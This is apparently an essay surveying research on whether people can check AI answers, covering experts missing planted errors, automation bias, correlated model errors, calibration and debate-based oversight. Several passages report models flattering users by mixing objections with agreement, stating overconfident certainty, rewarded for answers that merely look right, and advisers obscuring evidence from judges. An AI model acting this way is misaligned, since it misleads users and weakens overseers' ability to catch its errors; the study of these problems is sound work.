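If an undetected error costs $L$ and a detected one costs nothing, a check saves $p \times d \times L$ on average, so it is worth paying for only if $c_H$ is lower than that. With $p = 0.1$, $d = 0.5$ and a loss of $1,000, a check is worth up to $50. But if the company that supplies the answer bears only $100 of the loss and its customers bear the rest, the company gains $5 from each check, so it will skip a $20 check that is worthwhile overall. Catalini and colleagues call the harm that companies pass on to others in this way a "Trojan Horse" externality.

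They also expect a shortage of checkers. Juniors become experts partly by doing routine work, so a firm that automates this work trains fewer of the experts it will later need to review it. If premise 3 is right, the shortage would be a serious problem, because nobody else could take the experts' place.

One objection is that human time does not always limit verification. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems may share blind spots. That warning barely applies to Lean, because the kernel that checks its proofs is not a language model. But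 most questions in medicine or law have no formal statement for Lean to check.

The effort needed to check an answer also depends on how it is presented. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that scientific papers are hard to check because prose obscures the structure of the argument, so every reviewer has to work out again which evidence supports which claim. Ma proposes publishing each paper with a "blueprint" that sets out the claims, evidence and assumptions as separate linked parts. The author would do the extra work once, which would save time for every later checker.

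A model's medical answer could use this idea by listing the medicines it covered, with the label's wording for each pair. The patient could then spot a missing medicine, such as simvastatin, almost as easily as a false statement. But Ma shares the worry about how much work checking takes. Building a blueprint takes expert judgement, and Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem, since one improved model can produce many more papers and each paper still needs its own check.

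Another objection is that people can judge how far to trust a source without checking every answer. Suppose experts check 300 answers chosen at random and find no errors. If 1% or more of the model's answers were wrong, this would happen less than 5% of the time, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. The experts can then stop checking, and other people can rely on the model for similar questions as they would on a good reference book. This works only if the experts would have noticed any errors, and the sample doesn't show which later answers will be wrong. A hospital that writes thousands of prescriptions a week could still make dozens of mistakes at an error rate just under 1%, so it would want at least a database check on each prescription.

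## How well experts catch a model's errors

According to premise 4, experts who review a model's answers catch the errors. Researchers can test this by planting errors in the answers and counting how many the experts find. In most of these experiments, the experts found some errors but missed many others, including some they had the knowledge to recognise.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put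 deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians given the original advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases. Those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3% and ranked it first in 76.1%. These figures include the three cases in which both groups had the original advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians given flawed advice still ranked the right diagnosis first in roughly 60% of the cases with errors. Some of them may never have read the flawed advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

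The researchers blame automation bias for the lower scores. But the trial had no group that worked without the model, so it can't show how much harm the wrong advice did. Some physicians in the other group would probably have scored lower too without the model's help.

More experienced doctors resist wrong advice better, but only up to a point. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

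| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The exact figures don't apply in practice, because the researchers made up the suggestions and a hospital would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong this often. But clinicians have made similar mistakes with real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of programs that read heart tracings, in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs.

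### Specialists checking research reports

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gave experts the longer task of checking claims in "deep research" reports, which a model writes after searching the literature. The experts were PhD-level specialists who had each published in the field as a first author. They proposed research questions, picked the three reports they felt most confident about, and judged a sample of claims from each. About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by altering a sentence from a report, for example by reversing cause and effect. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

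Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. Because 120 of them contained a planted error, a reviewer who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists must therefore have accepted many false claims.

The researchers then showed them the verdicts of an AI agent that had checked the same claims, along with its reasons, and asked them to settle any disagreements. Huang and colleagues give the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of claims:

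| Specialist alone | Agent alone | Specialist after seeing the agent's verdict | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The agent alone judged 104 claims correctly, or 73%. With its help the specialists got 115 right, or 80%, which was better than either had done alone. They avoided 19 of the agent's 39 mistakes but kept eight wrong answers of their own when the agent was right. In the 16 cases where both were wrong, the specialists and the agent usually agreed, so no disagreement prompted another check.

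The specialists' accuracy rose to 85.3% and then 90.9% in two more rounds with stronger agents. The specialists judged the same claims each time, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity.

Experts also miss errors in work by other people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript. Training the reviewers helped little.

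AI reviewers may do better. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

### Having the knowledge and not using it

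Some experts miss an error because they lack the knowledge to see it, and others because they don't use the knowledge they have. If a model suggests clarithromycin for pneumonia in a patient who takes simvastatin, a junior doctor who has never learnt that the two drugs interact can't see what is wrong. A cardiologist who knows about the interaction might still approve the suggestion after thinking only about the pneumonia. Teaching more pharmacology would help the junior doctor, while the cardiologist needs a reminder to look at the patient's other medicines.

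In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had ten scientists ask a model questions about papers they had written themselves, then judge its answers. All ten noticed that the model had misinterpreted their work, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one noticed invented details in a citation, and that scientist noticed because their own name was wrong.

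The researchers then gave the scientists a checklist of error types, and at least five more of them found invented citation details. (The paper gives the number as five in its text but eight in its table.) This was the scientists' second look at the answers, which may also have helped.

*Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026), which concerns AI agents that answer questions about business data, reports both kinds of failure. A human reviewer passed nine faulty answers that automated checks later flagged. Five contained a database query with the wrong filter, which the reviewer confirmed on a second look. In the other four, the reviewer was unfamiliar with the measure the agent had calculated and had accepted the agent's interpretation.

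The specialists in the DeepFact study also confirmed the known answers to the hidden claims after the researchers revealed them. Recognising an error is easier than finding it, so this doesn't prove that they could have found every error with more effort. But it suggests that a lack of knowledge of the field was not the only reason they missed errors.

### Why experts overlook errors they could recognise

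Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Black Box Warning* quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argue that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think through what they have. As a result, a doctor may act on wrong advice, such as a recommendation to prescribe clarithromycin, or may overlook a danger because the system gave no warning.

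Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. The effect was particularly strong when a language model explained the suggestion.

Fluent writing may also make errors harder to catch, since a model's wrong answers read as well as its right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluency increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Post-training can also reward answers for looking right, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this makes errors in AI-written research harder for human reviewers to spot.

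Reviewers miss more errors when they are tired. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Checking a research report also takes long periods of attention. Huang and colleagues say that a report can contain hundreds of claims and take hours to check.

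People are also worse at finding things that are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained one, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. If the same rates applied to people checking a model's answers, they would miss a larger share of a better model's errors, but fewer errors overall. In 1,000 answers, they would miss three of the ten errors made by a model that is wrong 1% of the time, and 35 of the 500 made by a model that is wrong half the time.

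Most of the experiments included far more errors than a good model would make, so reviewers in everyday work may catch a smaller share. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases, and the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some evidence against strong automation bias in real clinics. It reports a trial in which some patients used a chatbot before they saw a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot and could do little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in the recorded diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The physicians probably didn't copy the chatbot's conclusions, but the analysis doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake in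 them.

### The checks that people skip

In an experiment, people know they are supposed to evaluate answers. To see what researchers do when nobody tells them to check, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academics, mostly PhD students, use language models for work the participants had already planned. They didn't tell the participants beforehand that the study was about verification.

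Six of the academics put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or another piece of research. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that this moment may never come. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them anyway. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of GPT-4 but thought it made no difference. Sometimes participants skipped further checks after one succeeded. For example, a participant who had confirmed one quotation did not check the next two.

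Prior knowledge affected whether the academics checked an answer. They often looked up a source when an answer conflicted with something they knew. When a paper was unfamiliar, they often accepted the summary because they knew nothing that could conflict with it. This supports part of premise 3, because knowledge of a field helps people decide which claims to look up, even if looking them up is easy.

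Scientists who write code rely mostly on informal checks. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts from a 2025 survey, in which researchers described one task and how they had judged the result. In 52.8% of the accounts, researchers said they had run the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. Some researchers may have done checks they didn't mention.

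Running a program shows whether it crashes, but a program with the wrong formula can run without crashing and produce a plausible graph. The researchers often had no known result to compare against, because they were exploring new data or simulating something they couldn't observe.

Experienced programmers reported much the same checks as beginners. People's confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they described. It depended more on their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. A reviewer saying that the code is fine is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tested it.

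Professional developers have better access to tests and formal reviews, but *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that they also tend to avoid reading code closely when finishing the task is the priority.

### What helps reviewers

Warnings can direct experts' attention to the answers that need checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* with 72 physicians who had AI training. Each physician evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families.

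The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or substantial. The physicians saw both kinds of information together, so the trial doesn't show which one helped. The traffic light could also give false reassurance when the other models share ChatGPT's mistake.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built an AI research system that records every step of its work, along with "audit agents" that help reviewers investigate by searching this record and rerunning analyses. They planted errors in the system's work and asked people to review it. Reviewers with an audit agent reported findings that matched the planted errors at nine times the rate of reviewers who had only the paper and the code. This ratio doesn't show how many errors either group missed.

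People and AI agents may also notice different things. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a team of agents ran X-ray measurements with a human scientist. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors that the team later corrected. The agents often diagnosed problems through code and logs. The human noticed, for instance, that the measurements had shifted towards the wrong crystal structure, which led the agents to find a bias in how they were collecting data. A human who catches a small share of the errors can therefore still catch some that nobody else would have found.

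### Experts with AI, experts alone and AI alone

Experts who miss many of a model's errors may still do better with the model than without it, but the evidence on diagnosis is mixed. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, and the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

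Some of the physicians may have overruled a model that was right, but others may never have seen its best answer because they were not used to writing prompts. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried a different arrangement with 70 clinicians and the same set of cases. The clinician and a customised version of GPT-4 each analysed the case, and the system then set out where they agreed and disagreed.

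Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The two ways of using the AI did not differ significantly overall, but clinicians did better on the final diagnosis and next steps when they saw the AI's analysis first. Deferring to an AI is harmful when the AI is wrong, and in these cases it was usually right.

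The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it. Among the clinicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. The clinicians' answers also influenced the AI's second opinion. In a sample of these cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A model would probably give a more independent check if the doctor didn't tell it the diagnosis first.

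The strongest evidence that experts gain from AI comes from breast screening, where the AI reads images and is not a language model. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. The AI marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Radiologists using the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with the AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

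There is less evidence about lawyers, although courts have sanctioned some for citing invented cases in their filings. In a 2025 randomised trial, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had senior law students do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool that retrieves sources, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. Students who used o1-preview left some hallucinations in their work, while the work of those who used the research tool contained about as many as that of students without AI. Practising lawyers might catch more hallucinations than the students did.

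Expert review could make an AI's answers worse if the AI alone does better than the experts. An essay in the medical journal JAMA, quoted in Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern on average in a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments. In the DeepFact study, however, specialists improved on the AI agent's results even though the agent did better than they did.

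If $p$ is again the model's error rate, and the expert corrects a share $d$ of its wrong answers but spoils a share $f$ of its right ones, review reduces the number of errors only if

$$p\,d > (1-p)\,f$$

In the first round with an agent in the DeepFact study, the agent was wrong 27% of the time ($p$). The specialists corrected 49% of its errors ($d$) and spoiled 8% of its right answers ($f$), so they removed more errors than they added. If $d$ and $f$ stayed the same, review would do more harm than good once the agent was wrong less than about 14% of the time. Both would probably fall, though, because people tend to defer more to a system that has worked well for them, and experts who defer more change fewer of its answers, right or wrong.

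## What a non-expert can check

Most people who ask a model about an illness or a contract have no expert to review the answer. If premise 3 is right, they cannot tell whether the answer is sound. They can look up some claims, as the patient can with the simvastatin leaflet, but that won't settle every question. Suppose the model's answer is that the patient's pneumonia needs an antibiotic, but a doctor thinks the pneumonia is viral and doesn't need one. Since the patient can't assess the diagnosis, the only option is to judge how reliable the model and the doctor are.

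### The novice's problem

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can distinguish a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Goldman discusses a modern version, in which a novice hears two apparent experts disagree and has no opinions about the field that could settle the matter. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in an expert blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a novice may still have reasons to think that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He lists five kinds of evidence:

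1. the arguments that each expert gives
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including degrees and licences
4. signs of interest or bias
5. the experts' track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, but if only experts can answer the questions in a field, it is unclear how a novice can tell whether past answers were right. His solution is that a novice may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it at another. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that they have a method, without knowing what it is. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can't diagnose the fault but can feel whether the room gets cold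 after a repair. Once novices have identified a few experts in this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

### Good arguments

A novice usually can't assess an expert's premises, but can notice that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, since a skilled debater can produce those without knowing more.

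Models are very good at producing persuasive replies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI systems and people tried to change the British public's views on political issues. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

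The advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were also bad at noticing inaccuracy. Their sense that a speaker had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were false.

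These were political questions on which people can reasonably differ, and most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. A patient with a medical question may also be more careful. But models are good at answering every objection at length, whether or not they are right about the pneumonia.

### Agreement between models

Someone who doubts one model's answer can easily ask another. Whether agreement between them is further evidence depends on how the second model produced its answer. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so even a thousand followers who agree add no evidence beyond the guru's word.

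He puts this in terms of probability. Let $H$ be the claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the events that the first and second sources assert it. The strength of their joint evidence is

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction measures what the second source adds. For a blind follower it is 1, because the follower agrees with the first source whether or not the claim is true.

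Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and a user thinks two drugs are as likely to interact as not. A yes from the first model multiplies the odds of an interaction by $0.9/0.1 = 9$, which raises the probability from 50% to 90%. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, a second yes multiplies the odds by another 9 and raises the probability to 98.8%. Now suppose instead that the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 5% of questions and both right on 85%, so the second yes multiplies the odds by only $(0.85/0.9)/0.5$, or about 1.9, and the probability reaches 94.4%. The chance of error after the two models agree is then 5.6%, more than four times the 1.2% it would be with independent errors.

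Different language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found strongly correlated errors in the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests overlapping training data and similar post-training as causes.

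Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that $n$ correlated ones are worth is

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With $n = 10$ and $\rho = 0.21$ this gives about 3.5, which matches their estimate. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth as much as five independent ones.

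A majority vote among models can do worse than a single model. On a test of Colombian law described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but someone who doesn't know Colombian law can't tell which one.

Disagreement between models is more useful to a novice than agreement. If two models contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so the user knows to look further. In the example with correlated errors, comparing the two answers would expose half of the first model's mistakes.

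### Credentials, interests and track records

Language models now do well enough on medical questions to pass the US medical licensing exam. When a person passes, we assume they can also do things the exam didn't test, such as getting a frightened patient to describe their symptoms, because the same training usually teaches both, but we can't assume this about a model.

A novice can more easily find out which interests might bias a person's claims than which might bias a model's answers. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can see who paid for a report. A model has no financial stake of its own, but it may have learnt about the drug from sponsored reports, and its answer may not mention them. Whoever runs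 the model can also instruct it to favour one side, as the researchers did in the persuasion experiments, and a user may never see the instructions.

A non-expert can check a model's track record more easily than a human expert's. Few patients can find out how often their doctor is right, but researchers can test a model on thousands of questions and publish the score. A score on Colombian law is much more useful to a tenant in Bogotá than a general claim that the model is good at law. But a published score measures how well the model answers researchers' questions, which may differ from the ones users ask.

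*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

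| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people using models did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions did not predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

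Part of the trouble was that people left important information out of their first message, in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. People also chose badly among the models' suggestions, and would have done almost as well by picking at random. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions in people's final answers were correct. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". These results are good evidence for premise 3, at least for medical questions.

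Another participant had a better method, which takes no medical training. This person seems to have held back some symptoms, waited for the model's suggestions, and then checked the suggestions against those symptoms.

The trial ran in autumn 2024 with models that are now old. Newer models may prompt for missing details more often, which would address the first problem. Better medical knowledge alone would not address it, because the models in the trial already named a relevant condition nearly every time when they were given the full details of the case.

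### Ways of judging a source that fail for chatbots

Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots defeat or weaken all the methods people use to judge claims they find online. In Magnus's view, a chatbot has no authority because it has a model of what people write but no model of the world. Style doesn't help either. People who write like physicists usually know some physics, but a chatbot can copy the style without the knowledge. A reader can still reject an obviously absurd answer, but plausibility is not a good reason to accept one, because a chatbot may present a guess in the same way as an established fact.

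People also test a source on what they already know and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. This makes sense with an ordinary source, because it would be a coincidence if the source became unreliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ended. Magnus tested ChatGPT on inductive risk, a topic in the philosophy of science, and its answers were sometimes pretty good. But when Magnus asked about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a little-known label for a closely related idea, ChatGPT once attributed it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone can see from the name that this is wrong. If ChatGPT had named any James, Rudner and Douglas, a reader who had tested it on inductive risk might well have believed the rest of its answer.

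The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus argues that several chatbots are little better than one, and that someone who also consults traditional sources hardly needs the chatbot.

Magnus's examples come from ChatGPT in 2023, and the argument about authority has aged worse than the points about style and about testing a source on familiar topics. Magnus knew of the Othello experiment but thought a chatbot could have such a model of the world only inside its model of language. The pre-eclampsia experiment makes it hard to argue that where the model sits matters to a patient. A chatbot with a search tool can also send the reader to a page with authority, such as an official drug label.

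### Whether judging experts takes expertise

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that novices can't use Goldman's evidence as he hopes, even when the experts are human. To tell whether scientists agree independently or merely follow one another, a novice would have to know how much scientists in that field should rely on each other. All scientists rely on each other a great deal, and the right amount varies between fields. In long-running disputes, such as that over climate change, both sides have speakers with good credentials, and each accuses the other of corrupt motives.

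Track records can mislead too. If a mechanic replaces a car's brake pads and the brakes work well, the owner knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a patient who takes an antibiotic that a model recommended and gets better may have had a viral infection that would have cleared up anyway.

Levy compares novices who use Goldman's criteria to experts who make confident claims outside their own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. In Levy's view, people do use the criteria, but only to extend trust they already have. For example, people who trust a university will trust a professor there. If they trust the wrong institutions, they will trust the wrong experts, even though they apply the criteria just as carefully.

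This is a serious problem in disputes where people work hard to mislead the public, but less so for a new model. Levy argues that where novices can easily see who has been right, they have usually settled the matter already. But a model released last month has had no time to build a reputation, so people can learn something new from a good test of it, though they still have to trust whoever ran the test.

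Levy's argument also weakens the claim that only experts can check a model. A cardiologist who reviews a model's advice about a patient's kidneys may be trespassing outside their field too. If checking requires expertise in the exact field, many of the professionals who now review answers don't qualify.

### Knowledge without checking

Like Hardwig, Levy thinks people can gain knowledge by trusting a reliable source, even if they couldn't defend that trust to someone who doubted it, so novices can still learn from experts. Most of what anyone knows about history or medicine comes from what other people have said or written, which philosophers call testimony.

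Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief based on testimony. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, a master's thesis by DuVall (2026), describes three main approaches: reductionism, anti-reductionism and hybrids of the two. Reductionists hold that the listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, thinks a listener who doesn't assess the speaker's sincerity and competence is gullible. Anti-reductionists such as Tyler Burge hold that people may accept what they are told unless they have stronger reasons not to. Goldman points out that evidence about the speaker matters on both views. If you listen with your eyes closed while someone describes passing cars, you may believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded.

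DuVall argues that a model can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances, but that nobody is justified in believing something merely because a model outputs it. Magnus adds that testimony normally requires a sincere speaker, and a chatbot can't be sincere because it has no beliefs. A website has no beliefs either, but Magnus still believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, because its track record is good enough for that purpose.

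A patient could trust a model's warning about simvastatin in the same way. If the model is reliable about common drug interactions, the patient can come to know about this one by believing the warning. Even if it is true, Premise 3 might then matter much less, because a reader with a reliable source doesn't need to tell sound answers from unsound ones.

A model's reliability, unlike the shop's, varies with the kind of question, and the patient can't tell where it drops. A novice would be much better off if the model accurately warned when it was likely to be wrong.

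### A model's stated confidence

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and its accuracy matches its confidence at every other level too. With such a model, a user who knows nothing about the subject could act on the high-confidence answers and take the others to an expert.

Current models vary a good deal in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. A user who relied on that stated confidence would expect about two errors in 100 answers and get about 18. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the material was clean, and mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried.

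ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated. Several got worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random and is honest about its chances, even though their accuracy was reasonable. So a user can't pick the most accurate model and assume that its confidence means something.

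A model's stated confidence can be too high on average and still be useful if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested for this on an unusual task, guessing an author's age. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when it was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so stated confidence mainly reflected which model had answered. It may be a better guide on questions of fact, where models have more information to work from.

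A model's estimates of its own chances can be far off on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry, each of which it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it settled about 10% of the conjectures. This selection method exaggerates the error, because choosing problems with high estimates will pick out many whose estimates are too high. Still, few people could have corrected the estimates, because judging how hard an open conjecture is takes a specialist.

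### How models respond to false claims

Users often start with a mistaken belief and depend on the model to point it out. *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) tested seven models in five languages. The researchers wrote messages in the voice of students and professors who asked for reading on a topic and mentioned a false statement about it. The models objected in only 65.3% of their replies, often indirectly, for instance by calling the statement an oversimplification. In 29.4% of all replies, they mixed objections with praise or agreement. They were less likely to object when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than when the user attributed it to a friend.

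The researchers then showed replies to 300 people, who rated the statements before and after reading. After reading an indirect objection, English speakers marked the false statement as inaccurate in only 28.7% of ratings. An explicit refutation raised this to 46.7%. The figures for German speakers were similar. The replies averaged almost 47 lines, and the objection took up two or three of them.

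The participants weren't looking for corrections because they thought they were judging the model's suggestions for search terms. People often read that way outside experiments too. A simple remedy is to ask only whether the statement is true, since the models flagged it as false more often when the message did just that. A patient who has read that clarithromycin is safe with statins should therefore ask the model whether it is, rather than mention it in passing while asking how long a course of antibiotics lasts.

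### Debate and critique

A user who reads one model's answer sees only one side. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy, and compare it with debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with human and AI judges. When the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time, judges were less accurate than with a debate. The adviser caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

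*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed beforehand, to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. Debate helped people correct their mistakes but did not help weaker AI models. A single adviser didn't help; accuracy was 51.25% before the advice and 48.75% after it.

These experiments show that people are bad at noticing when a lone adviser is misleading them, and that they do better when someone is trying to prove the adviser wrong. They don't show how often users go wrong in practice, because ordinary models don't argue for the wrong answer half of the time. The benefit of debate may also shrink as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight methods in which debate worked best, but all four worked less well as the system being overseen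 grew stronger.

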